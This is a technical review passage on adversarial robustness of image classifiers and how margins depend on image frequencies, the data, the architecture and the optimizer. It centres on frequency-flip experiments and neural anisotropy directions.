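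Maiya and colleagues conclude that the frequency content of adversarial examples depends on the dataset and is not generally high or low. On ImageNet, they found sensitivity mainly at low and middle frequencies, which agrees with the margin curves.

Studies of CIFAR-10 still disagree. Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations favour high frequencies, while Yin and colleagues found a flat spectrum and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found nearly even margins. Maiya and colleagues' frequency maps use histogram equalisation, which stretches the contrast of an image and can make a slight preference look strong. But their attacks confined to one frequency at a time also succeeded more often at high frequencies. The three teams used different networks and measures, so a modest preference for high frequencies would be compatible with most of the evidence.

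Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map of errors under single wave patterns also only appears to conflict with the margin curves, because it omits the high frequencies where the margins are large. It covers the 63 × 63 lowest frequencies, up to 31 cycles across the image, and shows an ordinary ResNet-50 to be sensitive at all but the lowest of them. This range corresponds to roughly the first four of the fourteen DCT windows, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found small margins.

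Removing high frequencies would not make a network robust, even where perturbations have most of their energy at those frequencies. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker can search the low frequencies instead and will easily find errors.

### Vision-language models

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and found failures in every frequency band. The frequency experiments used 400 multiple-choice questions and Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model of this kind. Adding random noise to the images changed about half of its answers, whether the noise was at low frequencies, high frequencies or all frequencies. PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 succeeded on 79% of the questions at low frequencies, 82% at high frequencies and 81% without any frequency restriction. Wani and colleagues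 conclude that the model depends on low and high frequencies together rather than mainly on low ones.

These results don't measure distances, so they don't contradict the margin curves. The paper's "margin" is a logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the model's answer and the next most likely one. If an attack at a fixed budget succeeds on about 80% of the questions in both bands, then most distances to the boundary are below the budget in both, but the distances in one band could still be several times larger than in the other. The budget is also large, since changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 12.

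The noise results are harder to interpret because the researchers filtered the noise to each band without rescaling it. A band with fewer frequencies therefore received weaker noise, so equal numbers of changed answers don't imply equal sensitivity. It is also odd that mild noise changed half of the answers, even though rotating the image changed 12% and pasting an answer letter onto it changed 19% in the same model. Minimum-norm attacks confined to each band would show whether vision-language models have the low-frequency pattern of ImageNet classifiers or the flatter pattern of CIFAR-10 classifiers.

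## Do margins follow when the frequencies of the images are swapped?

On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins follow the frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the frequencies in the images and trained new networks on them, the small margins moved from the low frequencies to the high ones. On CIFAR-10, the margins of ordinary networks are too even across the spectrum to show a reversal, but those of adversarially trained networks do show one. A fixed preference of the networks for low frequencies therefore can't explain the whole pattern. It is less clear that class information causes the small margins, because the reversal also moves everything else in the images.

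### The frequency flip

The flipped version x′ of an image x is

x′ = D⁻¹(flip(D(x))).

Here D computes the image's DCT coefficients, flip reverses their order horizontally and vertically, and D⁻¹ turns the result back into pixels. In an N × N image, the coefficient at position (k₁, k₂) moves to (N − 1 − k₁, N − 1 − k₂), so the lowest frequency swaps places with the highest. The labels stay the same.

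For example, if all four pixels in a row have brightness 1, the only non-zero coefficient is the lowest-frequency one, with a value of 2. The flip moves this 2 to the highest frequency, and the row becomes about (0.54, −1.31, 1.31, −0.54). The uniform row now alternates between positive and negative values, and three of its values lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The sum of squares is still 4.

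Let T stand for the whole map from x to x′. It is orthogonal, which means that it is linear and preserves ℓ2 lengths, because D and D⁻¹ preserve the sum of squares and flip only reorders the coefficients. The ℓ2 distance between any two images is therefore the same before and after. T is also its own inverse:

T(T(x)) = D⁻¹(flip(D(D⁻¹(flip(D(x)))))) = D⁻¹(flip(flip(D(x)))) = x.

Flipping an image twice gives back the original, so the flip destroys no information about the class. The lowest possible error rate is therefore the same for the flipped images as for the originals.

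A classifier with exactly mirrored margins therefore exists. If f is any classifier for ordinary images, then g(x′) = f(T(x′)) classifies a flipped image x′ by flipping it back to the original x and applying f. Adding δ to x′ has the same effect on g as adding T(δ) to x has on f, and δ and T(δ) have the same ℓ2 length. T turns a change with only high frequencies into one with only low frequencies, so the high-frequency margin of g equals the low-frequency margin of f. The flip also maps the sliding windows used to measure margins onto one another. On MNIST, for example, the first of the 21 windows lands exactly on the last.

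Training a fully connected network by gradient descent would find this classifier, or one just like it. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W. Replacing W with WT cancels the flip, and the cancellation continues through every training step. If the starting weights are independent normal random numbers, WT is as likely a starting point as W, so the flip mirrors the margins automatically. A convolutional network can't cancel the flip this way, because it applies the same small filters to every patch of the image. The experiment therefore needed convolutional networks to be informative.

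### Why the map has to preserve distances

Margins before and after a change of representation are comparable only if the change preserves distances in the chosen norm. The earlier linear classifier, with weights w = (3, 4), gives the input x = (2, −1) a score of 2. This score and every prediction stay the same if we rotate the plane so that w becomes (5, 0), or if we double the first coordinate of every input and halve its weight.

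| Representation | Input | Weights | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1) | (3, 4) | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| Rotated | (0.4, −2.2) | (5, 0) | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| First axis doubled | (4, −1) | (1.5, 4) | 2/4.27 ≈ 0.47 | 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36 |

The rotation keeps the ℓ2 margin and changes the ℓ∞ margin, while the rescaling changes both. In d dimensions, a rotation can change the ℓ∞ margin of a linear classifier by a factor of up to √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. The change is largest when the rotation turns weights spread evenly over all coordinates into weights concentrated on one, or the reverse.

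*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The inputs are spread evenly over a unit cube, and a cut at right angles to the first axis divides them into two classes. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can push a fraction 2ε of the inputs across the cut. An invertible map can send the same two classes to the two sides of a diagonal cut, where the coordinates add up to d/2, and the attack can then push at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of the inputs across. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, the fraction rises from 6% to at least 92%, even though a perfect classifier exists in both cases. With an ℓ2 budget of the same size, it would rise only from 6% to about 9%.

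Their experiments used milder changes to real images. They pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 away from middle grey and smoothed the strokes of MNIST digits, then trained new networks on each version. The accuracy of ordinary networks stayed about the same, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ones changed considerably. In a related test on digits rounded to pure black and white, a training method with a proof of robustness guaranteed an error under attack of at most 3.0%, compared with at most 37.7% on ordinary MNIST.

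All these changes alter the distances between images, so an attack with a fixed perturbation budget may be more effective on one version than on another for that reason alone. Ding and colleagues examined the distances between classes as a possible cause and reached no definite answer. The frequency flip avoids this problem if one measures margins in ℓ2.

### Results on the three datasets

On MNIST and ImageNet, networks trained on images with flipped frequencies had small margins at high frequencies and large margins at low frequencies, the reverse of networks trained on the original images. This held for LeNet and ResNet-18 on MNIST and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The result was the same on training and test images, and both along the diagonal of the DCT and on the full grid of windows.

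The new curves are not exact mirror images of the old ones. The published plots suggest that LeNet's largest margins shrank considerably on the flipped digits, since the scale of its margin map is marked up to 50 for ordinary digits but only 30 for flipped ones. The scale for ResNet-18 is marked up to 50 for both. The most likely reason for such differences is the influence of the architecture.

On CIFAR-10, swapping the frequencies didn't clearly change the margins of VGG-19, ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121. A nearly flat curve looks the same when reversed, so this result isn't evidence against the claim that margins follow the data.

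The supplement of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also reports test accuracies, in per cent. The last two columns show a network's accuracy on the kind of images it was not trained on.

| Data and network | Ordinary training and test | Flipped training and test | Ordinary training, flipped test | Flipped training, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35 | 99.34 | 18.73 | 10.52 |
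| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.53 | 99.52 | 11.88 | 16.59 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.39 | 87.42 | 10.63 | 10.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 88.67 | 10.00 | 9.91 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03 | 91.19 | 10.30 | 9.98 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15 | 68.12 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Accuracy in the cross-tests is at or near chance (10% for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.1% for ImageNet), so a network trained on one version evidently has no useful boundaries for the other. The reversed curves therefore come from newly learned boundaries, not from old ones that happen to work on both versions.

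Accuracy on the flipped images was almost unchanged on MNIST and one to two points lower on CIFAR-10, where the researchers used the same training settings for both versions. The eight-point drop on ImageNet is harder to interpret because the two networks were trained differently. The researchers downloaded the ordinary ResNet-50 already trained and did not know its training recipe. They trained the flipped one themselves, stopped at the 68th of 90 planned passes through the data to save computation, and did not tune the settings. These differences could explain some of the eight points, but it is hard to see how they could reverse a margin curve.

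### Adversarially trained networks

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial training, using PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. They had to define the permitted changes carefully. On ordinary images, the attack must stay within the ℓ2 budget and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. The flip preserves lengths, so it doesn't affect the budget, but it can move pixel values outside this range. For example, the uniform row of four pixels is a valid image, but its flipped version contains −1.31 and 1.31. An attack that clipped the flipped values to between 0 and 1 would badly distort the image and solve a different problem from the original one.

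The researchers therefore allowed a change to a flipped image exactly when the same change, flipped back, would be allowed on the original. The length limit is easy to apply in either representation, but the pixel range is easy to apply only in the original one. To satisfy both, they ran five rounds per step of Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between the two conditions and corrects for the interference between them. For ordinary images, they shortened the change once and clipped it once, so the two attacks are only nearly equivalent.

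With adversarial training, the margin curves reversed on CIFAR-10 as well as on MNIST. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks have much larger margins at high frequencies than at low ones, and after the flip the large margins were at the low frequencies. For two of the three networks, these margins were also smaller, judging by the scales of the margin maps for test images. The scale is marked up to 50 for ResNet-18 and 75 for DenseNet-121 on ordinary CIFAR-10, but only up to 30 for both on the flipped version. For VGG-19, it is marked up to 75 on both versions. There was no flipped counterpart for ImageNet, where the team used a public, adversarially trained ResNet-50.

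The perturbations that PGD produced during training also reversed in frequency. For a DenseNet-121, their energy was concentrated at low frequencies on ordinary CIFAR-10 and at high frequencies on flipped CIFAR-10, in all 50 passes through the data. This result doesn't depend on DeepFool, whose accuracy a reviewer had questioned.

Robust accuracy is where the two versions differ most. The table gives accuracies in per cent for adversarially trained networks.

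| Data and network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, flipped | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, flipped | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 98.32 | 98.29 | 76.01 | 74.68 | −1.3 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 98.89 | 98.75 | 80.26 | 81.97 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 73.76 | 71.39 | 50.15 | 35.64 | −14.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.20 | 73.64 | 52.38 | 37.24 | −15.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 82.90 | 78.32 | 54.86 | 42.32 | −12.5 |

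On MNIST, flipping the frequencies made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, it lowered robust accuracy by 13 to 15 points, but lowered the ordinary accuracy of networks without adversarial training by only one or two. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop in robust accuracy. VGG-19 lost 2.4 points on clean images and 14.5 under attack. Of the images that ResNet-18 classified correctly, 64% were still classified correctly under attack in the ordinary version and 51% in the flipped one.

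Ding and colleagues also found that clean accuracy stayed stable while robust accuracy did not, but their maps changed distances. Flipping the frequencies preserves both distances and class information. Any classifier with 52.38% robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 therefore has a mirrored counterpart with the same robust accuracy on the flipped version, under the correspondingly transformed attack. Adversarial training on flipped images did not find this counterpart. Better-tuned settings might recover some of the loss, since training used the ordinary settings for both versions.

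### Does the reversal prove that the data cause the margins?

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that margins do follow the swap. They note that two other possible causes of the margin pattern, the network architecture and the training algorithm, stay the same when only the data change. If either produced the pattern by itself, networks trained on flipped images would still have small margins at low frequencies, but their margins there are large.

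That reasoning supports the conclusion the paper draws directly from the curves, that the pattern isn't solely an effect of the architecture. Later the paper makes the stronger claim that margins are "necessarily caused by the information present in the data", which has two problems.

One is that natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, and the flip moves this variation together with the information about the class. The margins could be following either. In the earlier example of two classes at (1, 10) and (−1, −10), both coordinates are equally informative. A linear classifier that takes one step of gradient descent from zero has weights proportional to (1, 10), so its margin is smaller along the second axis. If one swaps the coordinates of the data, the margins swap too, and the smaller margin is again along the coordinate with the larger variation.

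Another synthetic dataset in the paper suggests that the size of the separation between classes matters for deep networks too. One direction separated the two classes perfectly but by a small distance, while a second separated them in large alternating steps. When the distance in the first direction was small enough compared with the steps in the second, the network was almost invariant to the first and relied on the second, even though the first was simpler to use.

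One could distinguish between the two explanations on real images by training networks on randomly shuffled labels and measuring their margins at each frequency. Shuffling the labels leaves the images unchanged but removes any real connection between them and their classes. If a network that had memorised the shuffled labels still had small margins at low frequencies on MNIST and at high frequencies on flipped MNIST, the variation would be enough to explain the reversal. If its margins were instead similar at all frequencies, class information would be the better explanation.

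The other difficulty is that the argument assumes "ceteris paribus", all else being equal, but the same architecture may fit the flipped data less well than the ordinary data. A change in the margins when the data change shows that the data matter, but not that they are the only factor. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are direct evidence that something else matters too. Robust accuracy reflects how many margins exceed the attack's budget, and for ResNet-18 it was 52% on the ordinary version and 37% on the flipped one. Unless the attack missed many more vulnerable images on the ordinary version, the margins differ even though both versions contain the same information. The data can determine which frequencies have the smaller margins without determining how large the margins are.

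### The reviewers' objections

The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues raised some of these issues in 2020. One reviewer thought the flip experiment was good but found the causal claim only tenuously supported, since the correlations on real images might have some other, unknown cause. The reviewer asked whether the researchers could demonstrate causation more convincingly on a real problem.

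In reply, the researchers repeated their argument from the flip and filtering experiments, that nobody knows which features of real datasets are discriminative, so the only way to establish the role of those features is to manipulate the data. This answers the worry that the result is only a correlation, because they changed the data and the margins changed too, but it doesn't show which property of the data was responsible. Another reviewer would raise their score only if the final paper addressed all possible confounding factors. The published version repeats the causal argument in nearly the same words as the reply, including "necessarily".

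One objection is that the experiments on real images used only one set of directions, the DCT, so the result may not be general. The researchers replied that the DCT approximates the transform that removes correlations between pixels, and that earlier work on frequencies had also used it. They expected that directions better matched to the features would give a sharper contrast between small and large margins, but said such directions are hard to find without knowing the features in advance. They also pointed to their control with a random basis, where the differences disappeared, including for the flipped networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This control supports using the DCT to measure margins, but it can't show whether margins would follow a different rearrangement of the data.

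Flipping the frequencies addresses part of the objection about DeepFool. If DeepFool overestimated margins at high frequencies regardless of the network, the curves for flipped images would still rise towards the high frequencies. But the flip can't rule out an error that depends on how sensitive the network is to a direction, because such an error would move with the data.

### Other rotations and other networks

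No published study appears to have repeated the flip experiment and measured margins on a vision transformer, or on real images with an orthogonal map other than the DCT flip. (A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, without the sliding filters of a convolutional network.) *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, presents the same curves and causal argument without a new test.

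The nearest thing to a repetition came from the same group. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, flipped CIFAR-10 in a different basis for each architecture. The basis consists of directions in input space, ordered by how readily that architecture separates classes along them. The researchers estimated them from networks with random weights, before any training. The flip is

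x′ = U flip(Uᵀx),

where the columns of U are the ordered directions. This map is also orthogonal and its own inverse, so it preserves distances and information just as the DCT flip does. Several convolutional networks reached a training error of about zero on both versions. On new images, however, those trained on the flipped version were significantly less accurate.

The researchers didn't measure margins in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the small margins moved. But it bears on "ceteris paribus". Networks trained on two versions of a dataset generalised very differently, even though the versions had the same information and the same distances and differed only in how they lined up with the architecture. The DCT flip lowered the accuracy of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks by only one or two points, so it may be a fairly gentle test. A harsher rotation could produce a weaker reversal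 of the margins, or none.

Studies of vision transformers have compared their sensitivity to different frequencies, but without retraining them on frequency-flipped images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2021) reports that they are less sensitive to high-frequency perturbations than convolutional networks are, and that the features they learn contain fewer high-frequency patterns. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) reports that transformers rely more on low frequencies and on phase (the positions of the wave patterns in an image), which can make them more vulnerable than convolutional networks to attacks that target particular frequencies. Retraining on flipped images could help show whether transformers prefer low frequencies by design or learn to use them because natural images are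 informative there, since both explanations fit these results.

A test with a vision transformer would have to reverse the frequencies of the whole image. The first layer of a standard vision transformer applies one matrix of weights to all the pixels in a patch. If the frequencies were reversed within each patch separately, that matrix could compensate for the reversal, just as the first layer of a fully connected network does. Under plain gradient descent, the margins would then follow the reversal automatically, and we would learn nothing about the data. Reversing the frequencies of the whole image mixes pixels from different patches, which the first layer can't undo.

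*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that the dataset alone does not determine the frequencies of adversarial perturbations. It compares ordinary networks with networks biased towards low frequencies, and the perturbations for the biased networks are more concentrated at low frequencies. The frequencies of a perturbation thus depend on both the dataset and the frequencies that the network favours. Margins probably depend on both as well, since the smallest perturbations point in the directions where margins are small.

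## How much of the margin pattern comes from the architecture?

The architecture influences how large a network's margins are and which of the available features the network uses, but it probably explains only a modest part of the pattern across frequencies. A fully connected network that learns by plain gradient descent has no preferred directions, so its margins follow any rotation of the data. Convolutional networks, however, have preferred directions, and pooling is a major source of them. These preferences can explain why swapping the frequencies of the images only roughly mirrored the margins, although nobody has measured how much of the mismatch they cause.

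### Learning without preferred directions

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, call a learning procedure orthogonally equivariant if rotating all the data makes no difference to its predictions. For any orthogonal matrix U, a classifier trained on the inputs Ux₁, Ux₂, … must make the same prediction for Ux as a classifier trained on x₁, x₂, … makes for x. If the procedure involves chance, the two predictions need only have the same probability distribution.

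Fully connected networks have this property because their first layer can compensate for any rotation of the input, as it can for the frequency flip. That layer computes Wx, and eᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs for the training input xᵢ.

1. The gradient with respect to W is G = Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, and a training step of size η changes W to W − ηG.
2. Now rotate the inputs and start from WUᵀ instead of W. The layer's outputs are WUᵀUxᵢ = Wxᵢ, the same as before, so the later layers and the eᵢ stay the same too.
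3. The new gradient is Σ eᵢ(Uxᵢ)ᵀ = GUᵀ, and the step leads to (W − ηG)Uᵀ. The two networks still differ only by the factor Uᵀ, and this remains true after every further step.
4. If the starting weights are independent normal numbers with equal variance, WUᵀ is as likely a starting point as W.

This argument does not depend on the later layers. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) cites a 2021 proof that covers any network with a fully connected input layer. Even a convolutional network would lose its preferred directions if a trainable fully connected layer were added in front of it.

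The margins then follow the rotation, for the same reason as with the frequency flip. Each ℓ2 margin of the original classifier in a subspace S equals the new classifier's matching margin in the rotated subspace. If the two classifiers were trained separately, they would start from different random weights, but their matching margins would differ only as much as those of two runs on the same data.

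The argument extends to adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, because a rotation leaves the set of permitted changes unchanged. With an ℓ∞ budget that set is a cube, which a rotation tilts, so the argument no longer holds.

A training procedure with no preferred directions can need far more data. Li and colleagues consider inputs with a single non-zero coordinate, either +1 or −1, whose sign is the label. After fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the new inputs are at right angles to everything in the training set. An equivariant procedure can use only the inner products between inputs, so it can't tell +1 from −1 for these, and it errs at least a quarter of the time overall. For another task, they prove that the number of examples every such procedure needs grows as d², while the number a small convolutional network needs doesn't depend on d. A procedure that favours suitable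 directions can therefore need much less data, but its margins no longer have to follow every rotation.

### Optimizers and penalties that depend on the axes

The proof needs the right optimizer, penalty and starting weights as well as the right architecture. This table adapts a list from Li and colleagues.

| Ingredient | Respects every rotation | Respects only reordering and sign changes of the coordinates |
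|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Adam, AdaGrad |
| Starting weights of the first layer | Independent normal | Independent draws from other symmetric distributions, such as a uniform one |
| Penalty on the weights | ℓ2 | ℓ1 and other ℓp norms |

The optimizer Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) attributes Adam's dependence on the axes to this division, and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that reordering the weights doesn't affect training with Adam, but rotating them can. A frequency flip reorders DCT coefficients, not pixels. It would therefore exactly mirror the margins of a fully connected network trained with Adam on DCT coefficients, but not necessarily those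 of one trained on pixels.

Rotating the data slightly can change the shape of the boundary a network learns with Adam. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer network on points in a plane, with two clusters in one class and one in the other. When the clusters lined up with the axes, the network trained with Adam learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one. After a rotation of less than six degrees, it learned a straight line. The same happened with sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient.

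DePavia and colleagues proved that, for suitable clusters, sign descent ends with the boundary x₁ = −x₂ however far the data are rotated, because every step changes a hidden unit's two input weights by equal amounts in the same direction. Since the boundary doesn't turn with the data, the margins can't either. Gradient descent also produced a straight boundary, but it turned with the data. The theorem concerns a simplified loss in two dimensions, so it doesn't indicate how large the effect would be for images.

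Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a test for whether an optimizer is rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating its gradients rotates its updates in the same way. An optimizer that uses only the current gradient G is equivariant exactly when its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where the matrix H depends on G only through GGᵀ. Replacing G with GUᵀ, where U is a rotation, leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the update is also multiplied by Uᵀ. Singh proves separately that Muon, a newer optimizer, and gradient descent with momentum are equivariant. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor are not. Singh studied rotations between two weight matrices inside a model, but the test also applies to rotations of the inputs because they change the first layer's gradient in the same way.

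### What convolution and pooling change

A convolutional layer can't absorb most rotations, because the rows of WUᵀ would no longer contain the same small filter in different positions.

Some rotations are still harmless to the convolution itself. For example, multiplying an image's pixels by +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern moves low frequencies to high ones. If the signs of the filter's weights alternate in the same way, the layer's outputs are the old outputs multiplied by a chessboard of signs. A network of purely linear convolutions could carry these signs through to its last layer and cancel them there. ReLU, the usual non-linear function, prevents this because it sets negative values to zero and so treats a value and its negative differently. Pooling, also common, merges neighbouring values into one, which can average an alternating pattern away. The DCT flip is similar to the chessboard,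 but it turned a uniform row of pixels into values that shrink towards the ends as well as alternate.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the preferences of complete networks in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*. They generated greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels in which a single direction v carried the class:

x = εyv + noise, with y = ±1.

The noise was at right angles to v, with a standard deviation of σ in every other direction. With ε = 1 and σ = 3, the noise had a typical length of about 96, compared with 1 for the signal. They used each pattern of the Fourier basis (a wave of a given frequency and orientation) as v in turn, and trained a new network on 10,000 images for each.

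Logistic regression classified the test images perfectly for every v and at every noise level. All the convolutional networks except LeNet fitted the training images almost perfectly at every frequency, but even DenseNet-121 performed well on new images at only a few frequencies and had memorised the noise at the others. The easy frequencies also differed between architectures. Without noise, the larger networks generalised well at every frequency, but LeNet still failed at a few.

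When the researchers removed all pooling layers, the networks performed about equally well at all frequencies. This gave them more capacity to memorise, yet their test accuracy improved, so excess capacity can't have caused the failures.

Pooling can produce a preference through aliasing, the mixing of frequencies that shrinking a photograph can also cause. If a layer averages pixels in pairs, waves with one and three cycles per eight pixels end up at the same frequency. The averaging passes about 85% of the first wave's power and 15% of the second's. If the first wave carries the class and the second is noise, the layer raises the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of 5.8. If the roles are reversed, it lowers the ratio by the same factor.

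An earlier filter could remove the noise before it reaches the pooling layer, so the loss of information isn't inevitable. But training may take a long time to find such a filter. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analysed a linear model of pooling in which the speed of learning depends on

ε²m(ℓ)² / (σ² max m²),

where m(ℓ) is the factor by which pooling scales the informative frequency ℓ. In the example with pairs of pixels, this ratio is 5.8 times smaller for the faster wave than for the slower one.

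### Neural anisotropy directions

An architecture may separate data most readily along directions other than Fourier patterns, which are used for convenience. For their architecture-specific flip of CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used neural anisotropy directions (NADs), which are orthonormal directions ranked by how readily the architecture separates data along them. They estimate the NADs by computing the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input for many sets of random weights, then taking the principal components of these gradients. On average, the output of an untrained network changes most steeply along the first NAD.

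For logistic regression and for a network with one hidden ReLU layer, the average squared slope is the same in every direction, so the directions have no preferred order. This agrees with the equivariance argument. For convolutional networks, the NADs differ widely. Those of ResNet-18 look like combs of spikes when plotted by frequency, and those of DenseNet-121 aren't ordered from low to high frequency either. "A preference for low frequencies" therefore describes the bias of these architectures only roughly.

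To get meaningful results, the researchers had to estimate each gradient from the change in output over a distance of 100 on either side of the starting point, even though the signal had length 1. The resulting slopes describe the network's coarse shape rather than its local behaviour, but they still predict what networks learn. When the informative direction v was one of the NADs, test accuracy fell steadily from the first NAD to the last, though ResNet-18 learned every direction when given enough training images.

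The researchers then replaced the content of every CIFAR-10 training image along a few directions with a mark of size 0.05, positive or negative, that identified the image's class. Two consecutive NADs in three colour channels provided enough directions for ten classes. A ResNet-18 could fit the training images using only the mark, which was absent from the test images. When the mark was in the first NADs, test accuracy was very low, so the network had relied on the mark and used little of the real content. The network reached almost its usual accuracy when the mark was in the last NADs. The mark had the same size and identified the class equally well in both cases, so the architecture's bias towards some directions determined whether the network used it.

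In the flip experiment, the researchers trained with momentum and an ℓ2 penalty. Neither depends on how the coordinate axes are rotated, so the architecture is the most likely cause of the drop in test accuracy.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, give the NADs a firmer theoretical basis. A linearized network replaces the real one with its first-order approximation around the starting weights. Its output is linear in the weights, and how easily it learns a given function depends on quantities that are fixed before training. For normally distributed inputs, they prove that the alignment between this model and the linear classifier with direction u is

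‖E[∂²f/∂x∂θ] u‖₂²,

where θ stands for the starting weights and E for the average over inputs. The matrix of second derivatives describes how moving the input changes the output's sensitivity to each weight. The directions u with the highest alignment are the first NADs. When the researchers trained real convolutional networks on tasks along these directions, the networks were much more accurate than their linearized versions, but both found the same directions easy or hard.

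### When preferences change the margins

The NAD experiments measured accuracy. A follow-up, *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues, 2021), examined the decision boundaries. It used two-channel images in which either channel was enough to identify the class. The signal was ±1 along a direction v₁ in the first channel and ±0.5 along a direction v₂ in the second, so in the plane of these two directions the classes are at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The maximum-margin boundary uses both directions and is √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 away from each class. Using only v₁ gives a margin of 1, and using only v₂ gives 0.5.

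When both directions were among the first NADs of a ResNet-18, the trained network behaved much like the classifier with the largest margin. When one direction was among the last NADs, the network tended to ignore that channel completely. Moving v₁ to a less favoured direction can therefore shrink the margin from about 1.12 to about 0.5, even though the change only rotates the data. The boundaries of a fully connected network looked the same for every combination, as the equivariance argument predicts. This experiment is the clearest evidence that architecture alone can change margins, although it used artificial data.

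The effect also appeared with real images. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and added a fourth channel in which a single direction separated the groups perfectly. A fully connected network always used the added channel. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it when its direction was among the first NADs, but otherwise they relied on the photographs, even though this gave lower accuracy and required a much more complicated boundary. Because the researchers chose the noise levels to make the switch clear, the experiment shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

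### The Fourier bias of linear convolutional networks

For very simple convolutional networks, one can state exactly which margins gradient descent makes large. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studies linear networks trained on linearly separable data, where many weight vectors classify every training example correctly. Among the weight vectors that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, a fully connected linear network trained by gradient descent approaches the direction of the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. A network with one convolutional layer and one final linear layer approaches the direction of the one whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest ℓ1 norm. The second result builds on an earlier theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues.

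This affects robustness because, by the formula for linear margins, a smaller dual norm of the weights means a larger margin. The ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients is the dual of the Fourier ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of a perturbation's largest Fourier coefficient. Gradient descent on this network therefore finds a classifier with the largest margin of any linear classifier against attackers who can change every frequency by up to ε.

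This bias ties the margins to the Fourier basis. A rotation doesn't change the ℓ2 norm of the weights, but it can change the ℓ1 norm, and minimising the ℓ1 norm favours weights concentrated on a few frequencies. Suppose only two frequencies vary, each contributes one coordinate, and the classes lie at opposite points. The table gives the ℓ2 margins of the two kinds of linear network.

| Class positions | Fully connected: any direction | First frequency | Second frequency | Convolutional: any direction | First frequency | Second frequency |
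|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±(2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | infinite |
| Swapped: ±(1, 2) | 2.24 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | infinite | 2 |
| Rotated: ±(2.24, 0) | 2.24 | 2.24 | infinite | 2.24 | 2.24 | infinite |

The convolutional network relies only on the more useful frequency, although the other also carries information about the class. Swapping the two frequencies swaps their margins exactly, because the Fourier ℓ1 norm weights all frequencies equally. But a rotation that mixes them changes the convolutional network's full margin from 2 to 2.24 and leaves the fully connected network's unchanged. So convolution can make margins depend on the basis without favouring low or high frequencies.

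The theorem covers deep networks only to a small extent. With L layers, an ℓ_{2/L} measure replaces the ℓ1 norm and favours concentration on few frequencies even more strongly, but gradient descent may stop at a suboptimal point. The theory also assumes filters as wide as the input, convolutions that wrap around the edges, and no ReLU or pooling. Faghri and colleagues found that training approached the predicted classifier slowly even with two layers.

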